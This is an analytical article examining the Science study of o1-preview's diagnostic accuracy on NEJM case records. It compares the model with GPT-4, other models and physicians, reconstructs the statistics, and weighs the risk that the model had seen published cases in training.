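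In another test, on six older diagnostic cases, o1-preview could offer only three possible diagnoses before settling on one. It scored 20 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources (95% interval −0.4 to 40.9). The difference just missed statistical significance, but six cases are too few to show that the advantage had disappeared. If anything, the result suggests that o1-preview can do well with a short list.

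The researchers already have all 143 of the model's lists, so they could check this directly by cutting each one after the fifth entry and grading it again. They could also report the lists' average length and how often the right disease was among the first three. The main text of the *Science* paper has none of these figures.

### "Nearly optimal"

Thomas Buckley, the study's other co-first author, said the results suggest that o1-preview is close to optimal on these cases, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. Faisal likewise thinks models have saturated benchmarks of this kind, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

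How much room the test leaves for improvement depends on which row of the table one reads. The 97.9% rate reflects only three failures in 143 cases, so a better model could hardly score higher. The exact rate leaves 31 cases to gain, and the first-place rate leaves about 68.

Probably no one could put the correct diagnosis first in every case. The opening presentation ends before the test that settles the diagnosis, and at that point two diseases may fit the findings about equally well. Even the best possible doctor would then sometimes put the wrong one first. Brodeur and colleagues don't estimate how often that happens in the 143 cases, so o1-preview's first-place rate of 52% could be fairly close to the limit or well short of it. "Nearly optimal" fairly describes only how often its lists contained something useful.

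## How does the result compare with GPT-4 and with later models?

For the NEJM cases, the *Science* study compares o1-preview with only one other model, GPT-4, on the 70 cases that Kanjee and colleagues had used in 2023. GPT-4 was a strong model for its time. In a study by Chiu and colleagues, which *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* summarizes, it did better than Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 on 102 cases from the same series.

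### GPT-4's results on the 70 cases

GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 27 of the 70 cases (39%) and listed it somewhere in 45 (64%). Its lists averaged nine entries, so the nine- and ten-entry lists in the preprint's three examples were typical. When the correct diagnosis was on the list, it ranked between second and third on average, but sometimes much lower. For a patient with neurosyphilis (Case 4-2022), GPT-4 put syphilis tenth out of 12, after Lyme disease and Ménière's disease, and still received a score of 5. The whole list appears in *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025).

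Kanjee and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 compared favorably with older diagnostic programs, but its score of 64% was similar to the 68% that one of them, Isabel, achieved on 50 other NEJM cases.

The *Science* paper reports 72.9% for GPT-4 rather than 64%, although both figures come from the same answers and scores. The 64% counts only exact diagnoses, which are the 45 lists that scored 5. The 72.9% also counts very close diagnoses, which scored 4. It corresponds to 51 lists, so six must have scored 4, including the one for the *Listeria* case. The remaining 19 lists scored 3 or less.

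Comparing GPT-4's 64% with o1-preview's 88.6% therefore mixes two measures and overstates o1-preview's lead as 24 percentage points instead of 16. Without o1-preview's exact-diagnosis rate on the 70 cases, the closest like-for-like comparison is o1-preview's 78.3% of 143 cases against GPT-4's 64% of 70, a gap of 14 points between two different sets of cases.

### The paired comparison

On the 70 shared cases, o1-preview's list contained an exact or very close diagnosis 62 times and GPT-4's 51 times. Brodeur and colleagues report a P value of 0.015 for the difference. In their case-by-case comparison, the two models did equally well on 48 cases, o1-preview did better on 17 and GPT-4 did better on five. These counts presumably compare full Bond scores and not just success or failure, because 17 minus 5 is 12, and o1-preview had 11 more successes than GPT-4.

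The P value comes from McNemar's test, which statisticians use when two methods attempt the same cases. A case that both models solved, or that both failed, gives no information about which is better. That leaves the cases that only one of them solved. If the models were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like a coin toss. The P value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the real one. With b for the number of cases that only o1-preview solved and c for the number that only GPT-4 solved, the formula is

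χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A larger χ² gives a smaller P value. Subtracting 1 is the *continuity correction*, which adjusts for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts.

The paper's main text doesn't give b and c, so the following values are a reconstruction. Because o1-preview had 11 more successes, b must be 11 more than c. A split of 13 to 2 would give P = 0.010, and a split of 15 to 4 would give P = 0.022. Only 14 to 3 matches the published value:

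χ² = (11 − 1)² / 17 = 5.88, P = 0.015

The full set of 70 cases would then look like this.

| | GPT-4 succeeded | GPT-4 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview succeeded | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| o1-preview failed | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 51 | 19 | 70 |

(The 48 cases that both models solved need not be the same 48 on which they had equal scores.)

o1-preview's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which cases NEJM published in those two years, but its size is much less certain. On the reconstructed split, the 95% interval for the 16-point lead is about 5 to 27 points.

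The result also depends on a few borderline grades. GPT-4's average score was 4.2, so at least eight of its 19 failures must have scored 3, one grade short of success. The *Erysipelothrix* list was one of them. If the graders had given a 4 to three such lists, all for cases that o1-preview solved, the split would have been 11 to 3, with a P value of 0.06. The newer model would still be ahead, but the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard.

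### How fair was the comparison?

GPT-4's 2023 scores served as a historical control, so other differences between the two studies could have widened or narrowed the gap.

The prompt is one possible cause. In *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Reese, Danis and colleagues (2024) reused the 2023 version. They quote some of its instructions to GPT-4, including "You do not need to explain your reasoning, just give the diagnosis/diagnoses." GPT-4 has no separate reasoning stage, so it can only work through a case in the text of its answer, and this instruction discouraged that. o1-preview reasons before it answers, whatever the prompt says. A doctor using GPT-4 could have asked it to think the case through first.

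This probably explains only a small part of the 16 points. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) reports modest gains from asking older models to reason step by step.

GPT-4 was also an old opponent. OpenAI had released it 18 months before o1-preview, and by September 2024 the company was offering a newer model, GPT-4o. Brodeur and colleagues did run GPT-4o alongside o1 for the emergency patients, where o1 did better overall. Doing the same for the NEJM cases would have meant grading some more lists, and it would have removed most of the doubts about the prompt and the graders. (It would not have removed the doubt about training data. Most of GPT-4's ended in September 2021, two years before o1-preview's, so o1-preview had more chance of having seen the 70 cases.)

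*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* reports a side-by-side test of this kind on other difficult cases, and o1-preview had no lead. The 104 cases came from the morning rounds of CPSolvers, an online teaching group. Given only the patient's history and physical examination, o1-preview named the right primary diagnosis in 40.2% of cases and GPT-4o in 41.2%. After the researchers added basic laboratory and imaging results, o1-preview and GPT-4 both reached 53.9%.

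Those figures count only the primary diagnosis, while the 88.6% counts diagnoses anywhere on the list, so both results can be right. But the CPSolvers result is a good reason not to assume that o1-preview beats GPT-4 on hard cases in general. The *Science* study also found no clear difference between the two models on its six older diagnostic cases, where the median score was 97% for o1-preview and 92% for GPT-4.

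Both models also seem to have had only one attempt at each NEJM case. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 four attempts at each of 75 cases and measured how consistently it ranked the correct diagnosis. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the rankings never changed, was 0.65. That figure is for the average of several runs, so a single run is less consistent. Some of the 17 cases that only one model solved could well have had a different result on another attempt. This makes the size of o1-preview's lead less certain but doesn't bias the comparison in its favor.

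### Other tests of GPT-4 on the same series

Other researchers' tests of GPT-4 on the Case Records suggest that its exact-diagnosis rate of 64% in 2023 was normal for a model given the full presentation, so o1-preview's lead is probably not inflated by an unusually poor GPT-4 result.

Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues used cases from January 2022 to November 2023, so their set only partly overlaps with the earlier one. GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis 68% of the time. This looks like the average for a single list rather than the result of pooling all four attempts, because the rates they give for individual specialties only work out as fractions of the 300 runs. The lists averaged 9.2 entries, about the same as in the 2023 study.

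The two studies disagree much more about how often the correct diagnosis was ranked first. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues found that it was in only 22% of cases, against 39% for Kanjee and colleagues. They noted the discrepancy but didn't explain it. They had removed text that referred to figures and tables, which may have removed some clues. Their prompt also asked for rare diseases where those were the best explanation, but this is unlikely to be the cause, since of the three prompts they tried, they chose the one that most often put the correct diagnosis first.

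The mix of cases also affects a model's score. In the same study, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis 83% of the time for cancers and blood diseases, but only 53% of the time for a group that included infections and hormone disorders. A model could score several points higher in a year with more cancer cases.

Reese and colleagues obtained far lower scores than the 2023 study on nearly the same cases, with the same instructions and Bond scale. GPT-4 listed the exact diagnosis in 29 of 75 cases (39%) and put it first in 17%. The most obvious reason is that GPT-4 was given less of each case. Reese and colleagues cut each case off after the first doctor's opening section, but the presentation often continues with other speakers. In Case 26-2022, for example, GPT-4 never received the next speaker's description of small opacities in the upper lungs on a chest X-ray.

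When they repeated the test eight weeks later, OpenAI had replaced the model with a newer version of GPT-4. On identical prompts, the number of exact diagnoses fell from 29 to 19. (Another passage of their paper gives 16 for the newer version.) They hadn't measured how much the answers vary from run to run, so they can't say how much of the drop was due to the new version. But "GPT-4" clearly doesn't refer to one fixed level of skill, and the 72.9% is the result for whichever version Kanjee and colleagues were using in early 2023.

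Scores from other collections of cases are even less useful for comparison. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* gives results for GPT-4 on 392 case reports published elsewhere. GPT-4 listed a correct diagnosis in 86.7% of them and put it first in 54.6%. Both figures are higher than o1-preview's on the NEJM cases (78.3% and 52%), but they don't show that GPT-4 is the better diagnostician, because the models were tested on different cases.

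### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1

Buckley, Crowe and colleagues tested a third model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same 70 cases in August 2024, a month before o1-preview came out. Meta had released Llama for anyone to download, and it has no built-in reasoning stage. Llama listed the exact diagnosis in 49 cases (70%) and put it first in 29 (41%). GPT-4 listed it in 45 (64%).

Gaige reports in *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases* that Arjun Manrai, the senior author, called it "stunning" that Llama had caught up so quickly. The evidence shows that Llama had roughly caught up with GPT-4, but not that it had overtaken it. Llama's lead of four cases could easily be chance (P = 0.35), and Buckley, Crowe and colleagues acknowledge that 70 cases give little power to tell two models apart.

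Llama, which has no reasoning stage, reached 70% by the summer of 2024. Some of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 therefore probably came from 18 months of general progress, including newer training text, rather than from reasoning.

The Llama study also reports two figures for the GPT-4 baseline that differ from the original paper's, and it doesn't explain either difference. It gives 26 correct first diagnoses, one fewer than the original. It also gives a κ of 0.39 for agreement between the graders of GPT-4's answers, where the original has 0.57, although both papers report the same 46 agreements out of 70. If the lower κ is right, the GPT-4 scores that o1-preview was compared with were less reliable than they seemed in 2023.

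DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did no better than GPT-4. Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, tested it on 100 cases published between August 2022 and January 2025. It put the correct diagnosis first in 35% of cases and included it anywhere in its list in 48%. They compared these results with the same GPT-4 scores from 2023. Unlike Brodeur and colleagues, they could not compare the models case by case, because most of their cases were new. Different doctors also did the grading, so DeepSeek-R1's 16-point deficit in listing the correct diagnosis (P = 0.036) may partly reflect harder cases or stricter graders.

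The DeepSeek lists averaged 11.9 entries, almost three more than GPT-4's, but contained the right disease less often.

DeepSeek-R1's average Bond score was nevertheless 4.2, the same as GPT-4's. Only 48 of its lists scored 5, so at least 19 others must have scored 4 to produce that average. Its exact-or-very-close rate was therefore at least 67%, which is not far below GPT-4's 72.9%, and it was possibly higher than GPT-4's. The missing exact rate for o1-preview on the 70 shared cases matters because a model can be well behind on exact diagnoses but about level on exact-or-very-close ones.

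| Study | Model | Cases | Exact diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanjee and colleagues | GPT-4 | 70, from 2021–2022 | 64% | 39% |
| Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues | GPT-4 | 75, from 2022–2023 | 68% | 22% |
| Reese and colleagues | GPT-4, given only the opening section | 75, from 2021–2022 | 39% | 17% |
| Buckley, Crowe and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | 70, from 2021–2022 | 70% | 41% |
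| Chan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 100, from 2022–2025 | 48% | 35% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | o1-preview | 143, from 2021–2024 | 78.3% | 52% |

o1-preview has the highest figure in both columns. Only the Llama and GPT-4 results on the 70 shared cases come from the same set of presentations, so the other gaps in the table are rough indications at best.

### CPC-Bench and newer models

A better way to compare models is to give them the same cases and grade them the same way. Buckley, Conci and colleagues built CPC-Bench for this purpose. Its ten tasks, drawn from all 7,102 Case Records and from NEJM's image quizzes, include choosing tests, finding literature and interpreting images.

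The differential diagnosis task is similar to the one o1-preview was given. For each of 377 cases from 2015 onward, a model reads the whole "Presentation of Case" and returns a ranked list of ten diagnoses, so no model can score higher by writing a longer list. Another language model, GPT-4.1, grades each list in place of doctors, by whether it includes the correct diagnosis and at what position. The researchers compared GPT-4.1's grades with doctors' grades for 1,467 lists from earlier studies, and they agreed 86% of the time.

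| Model | Developer | Correct diagnosis in the first ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 84% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 78% | 74–82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | 69% | 64–73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 58% | 53–63% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 44% | not given |

OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1-preview, also put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases. Buckley, Conci and colleagues found similar performance on cases too recent for the models to have seen in training.

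The six-point gap between o3's 84% on CPC-Bench and o1-preview's 78.3% doesn't reliably measure how much the newer model improved. Llama scored 70% when doctors graded it on the 70 older cases, but 58% on CPC-Bench. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the cases, the judge, the limit of ten entries or chance. If CPC-Bench is simply the harder test, o3's real gain over o1-preview is larger than six points.

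But o1-preview's results on 101 cases, which allenlimd quotes from the *Science* supplement, would put it about level with o3, or even ahead in how often it ranked the correct diagnosis first. The correct diagnosis was among its first ten in 81.2% of cases and ranked first in 66.3%. The text of the CPC-Bench paper gives no score for o1-preview that could settle the comparison.

Comparisons within CPC-Bench are much more reliable. The rise from GPT-3.5's 44% to o3's 84% is far too large to be due to chance, and OpenAI achieved it without training either model specifically for medicine. Buckley, Conci and colleagues attribute the progress to larger models and to reasoning before answering. The scores are consistent with that, but they aren't enough to separate the two causes, because the models also differ in their training data and in many other ways that their developers haven't disclosed.

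The newest models in the table date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Researchers can submit newer models to a public leaderboard, but the top-ten measure may leave little room to show improvement. Buckley, Conci and colleagues already describe it as approaching saturation. The judge disagreed with doctors on 14% of the lists used to check it, and o3 was only 16 points short of a perfect top-ten score, so some of o3's remaining failures may be grading errors. There is more room for improvement in ranking the correct disease first, since o3 put another disease at the top of its list in 40% of cases.

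## How well do doctors do on the same cases?

Twenty general doctors who could search the internet listed the correct diagnosis in fewer than half of a large set of NEJM cases. o1-preview listed it in about four-fifths of the more recent ones. The experts who discuss the cases at the hospital do far better than those twenty doctors, and nobody has shown that o1-preview beats the experts.

The researchers recruited no doctors for the experiment on the 143 cases. The "baseline of hundreds of physicians" in the preprint's abstract refers to doctors who had answered the questions used in other experiments. For the NEJM cases, the preprint compares o1-preview only with other programs. The *Science* paper adds a comparison with doctors on 101 of the cases, using results from an earlier Google study. Like GPT-4's scores, these results are a historical control. o1-preview outperformed the doctors,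 as lifespan.io reports in *"Thinking" AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*.

### Twenty doctors and 302 cases

The Google study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*. It was first posted as a preprint with the same main figures (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), so the doctors did their work before o1-preview existed. The study's purpose was to test AMIE, a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model with extra training on medical questions, conversations and records.

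The 302 cases were diagnostic Case Records from June 2013 to August 2023. The doctors were board-certified US internists with 3 to 32 years of experience (median 9). They read each case without the expert's discussion or the results that settled the diagnosis. They could see the images and tables from the patient's admission, whereas AMIE received only the text.

McDuff and colleagues put the doctors into ten pairs matched by experience and gave each pair about 30 cases. Both doctors in a pair read every case and wrote their own list of three to ten diagnoses without help. Then one of them, chosen at random for each case, revised their list using search engines and medical references. The other revised theirs using AMIE and could also use the same references. Nineteen specialists, who had the full case reports, graded the lists without knowing where each had come from. Only one specialist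 graded each case.

The last row of the table gives o1-preview's results on the 101 shared cases, which allenlimd quotes from the *Science* supplement.

| Who made the list | Cases | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 302 | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 302 | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 302 | 25.2% | 51.8% |
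| AMIE alone | 302 | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| o1-preview | 101 | 66.3% | 81.2% |

Doctors who revised their lists using search added the correct diagnosis to 37 and dropped it from 12. Those who used AMIE added it to 73 and dropped it from 11. AMIE was much better at reminding doctors of a disease they had missed than at helping them choose between diseases, since they put the correct diagnosis first about as often with AMIE as with search.

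The doctors also did worse with AMIE than AMIE did alone. In interviews after the study, some said they had stuck to their first ideas, or that their follow-up questions had misled the model. A high score for a model on its own therefore doesn't show how well a doctor using it would do.

### How large is o1-preview's lead?

The table compares o1-preview's results on 101 cases with the doctors' results on 302. The eLetter gives no figures for the doctors on the shared cases alone. If those cases were easier than the rest, the table would exaggerate the model's lead.

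The Google study gives enough detail to check this. Its set had 36 cases from 2021, 39 from 2022 and 26 from 2023. These add up to 101, so they are almost certainly the shared cases. McDuff and colleagues also report separate results for the 2022 and 2023 cases, because they found no copies of those in AMIE's training text. (They label this group as 56 cases, but the percentages only work out as fractions of 65, the number of cases from those two years.) With search, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 29.2% of these cases and had it anywhere on their list in 46.2%. Both figures are only slightly higher than those for the full set.

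The doctors would still have done worse than o1-preview even if they had solved all 36 remaining shared cases, which are from 2021. They would have listed the correct diagnosis in 66 of the 101 cases, compared with o1-preview's 82, and put it first in 55, compared with 67.

The exact size of the lead is less certain, because the two studies differed in several ways:

- **Grading.** Different people graded the doctors and o1-preview. McDuff and colleagues got different results for GPT-4 from those of Kanjee and colleagues, even on the same 70 cases. They think the likely reason is disagreement over how specific a diagnosis must be to count as correct.
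- **Case text.** o1-preview read the whole "Presentation of Case". The doctors read the history of the illness with the admission scans and laboratory results, which may have left out some of what the model had. GPT-4's exact rate was 25 points lower when Reese and colleagues gave it only the opening section.
- **Effort.** The doctors were paid at market rates with no bonus for accuracy, and spent an average of about seven minutes revising each list.

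The images and tables, on the other hand, gave the doctors information that o1-preview didn't have.

List length probably matters less. The doctors' lists had a median of six entries without help and seven with search, while o1-preview's had no length limit. To test whether AMIE's ten-entry lists had given it an advantage, McDuff and colleagues cut each one to the length of the doctor's list, and AMIE's score stayed at about 59%.

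AMIE's results are weaker than o1-preview's, but they come from a fairer comparison. The same specialists graded AMIE and the doctors on the same cases, without knowing which lists came from a model. AMIE listed the correct diagnosis in 59% of cases, compared with 44% for doctors using search. Its first diagnosis was correct only five percentage points more often than theirs. These results make it more plausible that a newer model outperformed these doctors, but not that the whole gap in the table reflects diagnostic skill.

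### Why is the first-place rate 66% here and 52% elsewhere?

The 52% rate for all 143 cases would leave just seven or eight correct first diagnoses among the 42 cases outside the shared set.

A looser standard for a correct diagnosis should have raised the top-10 figure as well as the first-place rate, but the top-10 figure is 81.2%, only three points above the 78.3% exact rate for all 143 cases. The graders may have judged first place differently in the two analyses, which would not affect the top-10 figure.

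o1-preview may also have seen the older cases in training. If the shared set ends in August 2023, all of it predates the model's pretraining cutoff, while most of the other 42 cases came later. But o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in about 30 of those 42, so memory would have to have affected where it ranked the diagnosis much more than whether it listed it.

Neither the preprint nor the eLetter explains the difference. The 52% figure is safer to quote because it covers every case and comes with a description of how the researchers graded the lists. It is still about twice the rate for doctors with search.

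### Which doctors make a fair comparison?

The right comparison depends on what the model is for. A generalist with a puzzling patient might want to know whether o1-preview would think of something that an ordinary search would miss. For that purpose, the model is best compared with generalists who can use search. Doctors' unaided results are less useful, because in practice they can look things up.

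The doctors in the Google study were all internists, but some of the cases were outside their field. In the 33 pediatric cases, they listed the correct diagnosis 33% of the time with search. Their results on the 159 internal medicine cases were little better than their overall results. They listed the correct diagnosis in 48% of these cases and put it first in 24.5%. Their results are similar to those of the two physicians on the Fritz team, who identified the diagnosis in 28% of a different set of NEJM cases.

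Specialists would be harder to outperform than generalists, because internal medicine includes rare diseases of the blood, joints and kidneys that a generalist may never have seen. Patients with these diseases often end up with a specialist. None of these studies tested specialists on the shared cases. McDuff and colleagues recruited 19 specialists, but only as graders who already had the correct diagnoses.

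The hardest comparison for a model is with the *discussant*, the expert who works through the case at the hospital conference. Buckley, Conci and colleagues found the discussant's diagnosis and the confirmed diagnosis for 5,673 cases published since 1923. They compared the discussants' accuracy with that of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3.

| Period | Discussants | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
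| 1940s | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| 1970s | 82% | 73% | 85% |
| 2000s–2010s | 86% | 70% | 87% |

The experts' 86% is far above any result from the twenty generalists. It is close to the 81% of diagnoses that the experts found in the INTERNIST-1 study.

o3 looks level with the experts from the 1970s on, but the two columns may not measure the same thing. o3's 87% is much closer to its top-10 accuracy on recent cases (84%) than to its first-place rate (60%), so the table probably gives the model credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere on its list. If the experts' score counts only the diagnosis they settled on, they were still well ahead.

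The discussants had advantages too. Some already knew the diagnosis. They also wrote up their discussions after the live conference, which leaves room for hindsight. If the hospital chose an expert in the relevant field, the invitation hinted at the diagnosis. The discussants also approached the task differently from the generalists. On 75 cases, Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues counted an average of 16.8 diagnoses per discussant, nearly three times as many as in a typical list in the Google study.

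Buckley, Conci and colleagues do not report a result for o1-preview. The model's first-place rate, whether 52% or 66%, is well below the discussants' 86% on earlier cases, and even its top-10 accuracy of 81.2% is slightly below that 86%. The preprint's title calls the model's performance "superhuman", but the *Science* title omits the word. On these cases, the evidence supports "superhuman" only if the model is being compared with generalists.

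### Dr. CaBot against the original discussants

Buckley, Conci and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the *Science* study, also tried to compare a machine with the discussants directly. They built Dr. CaBot, which writes a full discussion of a case in the style of a hospital expert and can present it as a narrated video. It runs on o3 and can search a collection of medical abstracts up to 25 times per case, so its results are weak evidence of how well o1-preview performs.

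The comparison used 27 cases published from 2023 onward. Five internal medicine physicians, three of them residents, read CaBot's written discussion of a case next to the published one and tried to tell which was which. They were right in only 16 of 62 trials (26%, 95% interval 17 to 38%).

The physicians did significantly worse than random guessing, which would have been right about half the time. They must therefore have noticed differences between the two kinds of writing, but they usually took CaBot for the human. One complained that an expert's text was extremely verbose and wrote, "if it's a physician I would be shocked". The result suggests that CaBot matched the readers' idea of a human expert better than the real experts did, although Buckley, Conci and colleagues describe its presentations as "often indistinguishable from human work".

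The researchers gave CaBot two published discussions of similar cases to imitate, told it to avoid bullet points and concluding summaries, and revised it after feedback from physicians. The guessing test therefore mostly measures how well CaBot imitates the style of published case discussions.

On 22 of the cases, physicians also rated both discussions from 1 to 5 on overall quality, justification of the diagnosis, quality of citations and how well they would engage a learner. CaBot scored higher on all four. These ratings are more informative than the guesses, because a doctor who wants to learn from a case needs a clear argument with good references. But none of the ratings measures whether the diagnosis was correct, so a well-written argument for the wrong disease could score highly.

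The choice of readers and cases may also have favored CaBot. The readers were general internists and trainees, who might miss subtle errors that a specialist would catch. The researchers left out cases in which the discussant had made figures or tables to support the diagnosis, and those cases may include some of the experts' best teaching.

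## Could the model have seen the answers before?

NEJM had published about three-quarters of the 143 test cases, with their diagnoses, before o1-preview's pretraining data ended in October 2023. The model could have seen many of the answers. Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs that this had helped and found none, but they had too few cases from after the cutoff to rule out a sizable effect. Other evidence makes it unlikely that memory explains most of the result.

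### How a published answer gets into a model

Researchers call it *contamination* when a model's training data includes material from the test. The most direct source is the NEJM article itself, or a copy on another website. McDuff and colleagues at Google could check for this because they had access to their own model's training text. They searched it for any passage of 512 characters (roughly 80 words) that also appeared in one of their 302 NEJM cases. They found at least one match for 51 cases (16.9%), all from before 2022. Their model, AMIE, did about equally well on cases from before 2022 and on later ones.

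A search for identical passages misses summaries and commentary, which can give away an answer in one sentence. For example, a blog post could put the diagnosis next to the title of Case 28-2025, "A 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever, and hypoxemia", without copying any of the case. AI research also creates copies. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, took 300 NEJM cases from 2015 to 2023, with their diagnoses, from a dataset based on a 2024 study. That copy probably came too late for o1-preview's pretraining, but newer models could have seen it.

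A paywall may not keep text out of training data either. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI models on books from the technology publisher O'Reilly Media. They showed each model a real paragraph alongside three paraphrases and asked it to pick the original. They then measured how well its success rate distinguished books published before its training cutoff from books published later, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, which has the same stated cutoff as o1-preview, scored 0.82 on paywalled text (95% interval 0.60 to 0.96). This suggests GPT-4o had seen some of the books, though the sample was only 24 books and a smaller model with the same cutoff scored near chance.

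Outsiders can't search OpenAI's training data as Google's researchers searched theirs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions public and licensed data but explicitly omits how the company built the dataset. Aldo Faisal told the Science Media Centre that the training data for the model in the *Science* study is a trade secret.

To check whether a model has seen a case before, outsiders can only question the finished model. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models the title and first sentence of published case reports and asked for the second sentence. They read the 10% of answers closest to the original text and found no exact matches. But a model can remember a diagnosis after forgetting the wording of the case, and *EarlyDx* (2026), another medical benchmark, notes that no test of this kind can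 rule out exposure that influenced a model without leaving word-for-word recall.

### The before-and-after test

Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's exact rate on cases from before and after its cutoff. It was 79.8% before and 73.5% after (P = 0.59). The paper's main text gives no case counts, but these are the only ones that fit both percentages and the total of 112 exact diagnoses:

| Case published | Exact diagnosis on the list | Not on the list | Total | Exact rate |
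|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 87 | 22 | 109 | 79.8% |
| After the cutoff | 25 | 9 | 34 | 73.5% |
| All cases | 112 | 31 | 143 | 78.3% |

A chi-square test with a continuity correction on these counts also gives P = 0.59. A gap of this size could easily be chance, but that doesn't show that the real gap is zero, especially with so few new cases. An approximate 95% interval shows which gaps are still plausible:

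(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two exact rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. The result is 6.3 ± 16.6 percentage points, so the real difference could be from about 10 points in favor of the newer cases to 23 points in favor of the older ones. If the difference were 23 points and memory were its only cause, about 25 of o1-preview's 87 successes on the older cases would have come from memory.

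Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of newer cases. If memory had added 10 percentage points to the rate on older cases, a test of this size would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting it. The effect would have to be about 25 points for that chance to reach 80%.

The safest estimate of o1-preview's exact rate on unfamiliar cases is therefore 73.5%, its rate on the 34 newer cases, with a 95% interval of about 56 to 87%. Even the bottom of that interval is above the 44.5% that generalists with search achieved in the Google study, although that study used different cases. The interval also includes GPT-4's 64%, so the newer cases alone can't show that o1-preview was the better model.

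If o1-preview had memorized all 109 older cases, it would have scored nearly perfectly on them. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, researchers deliberately gave two AI systems the released cases and recommended answers, pasting them into one system's prompt and training the other on them. Both systems scored nearly perfectly on the released cases and clearly lower on the private ones. o1-preview missed the exact diagnosis in 22 of the older cases, so it clearly hadn't memorized them all. It could still have remembered some of them, or half-remembered a detail that pointed to the right disease.

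### What else could affect the gap?

The newer cases may have been harder or easier than the older ones. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues found large differences between specialties for GPT-4, so a different mix of diseases could easily move the rate by six points. Harder cases could explain the whole drop, but if the newer cases were easier, the benefit from memory could be larger than the drop suggests.

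An earlier test of GPT-4 had the opposite result. MobiHealthNews' *GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers in diagnosing complex clinical cases* reports that the model solved 52.7% of cases published up to its September 2021 cutoff and 75% of later ones. Having seen a case is unlikely to make a model worse at diagnosing it. The percentages imply about 30 older cases and only eight newer ones, so GPT-4 solved about two more of the newer cases than it would have at its success rate on the older ones.

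Running GPT-4 on all 143 cases would help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of memory, because its training data should include almost nothing published after September 2021. If GPT-4's rate of exact diagnoses also fell between the 2022 and 2024 cases, the newer cases were probably harder. If only o1-preview's rate fell, memory would be a more likely explanation.

The cutoff is also not exact. GPT-4's training data included a small amount of text from after its stated cutoff, and the same may be true of o1-preview. Models also often have little information about the last months before their cutoff, as *ViAdminShift* (2026), a study of how models handle changed facts, notes from earlier research. o1-preview may therefore have retained almost nothing about a case from the summer of 2023. Both problems make the two groups more alike and would tend to shrink any gap due to memory.

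Brodeur and colleagues report this comparison only for the exact rate. The first-place rate would probably be more sensitive to memorization, because a model that remembered a case would likely put the correct diagnosis first.

### Did GPT-4 have the same chance to see the answers?

All 70 cases in the comparison with GPT-4 were published in 2021 and 2022, well before o1-preview's cutoff. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. If the cases were spread evenly over the two years, about 26 were published early enough to be in that data. The other 44 or so could have been in o1-preview's training data but probably not in GPT-4's, which included only a small amount of later text.

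The before-and-after test can't show whether memory affected the comparison, because none of the 34 newer cases is among the 70 compared. On the reconstructed counts, o1-preview's lead would no longer be statistically significant if memory accounted for just three of the cases that only it solved.

The researchers could check for this in their existing data by comparing the models separately on cases from before and after September 2021. A much larger lead for o1-preview on the later cases would suggest that memory had helped, but with groups of about 26 and 44 cases, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

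Other tests of GPT-4 give little sign that having seen cases before helped it much. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues chose 75 cases from January 2022 onward to avoid GPT-4's training data. On these cases, GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis about as often as it had in the 2023 study, which included some cases it could have seen.

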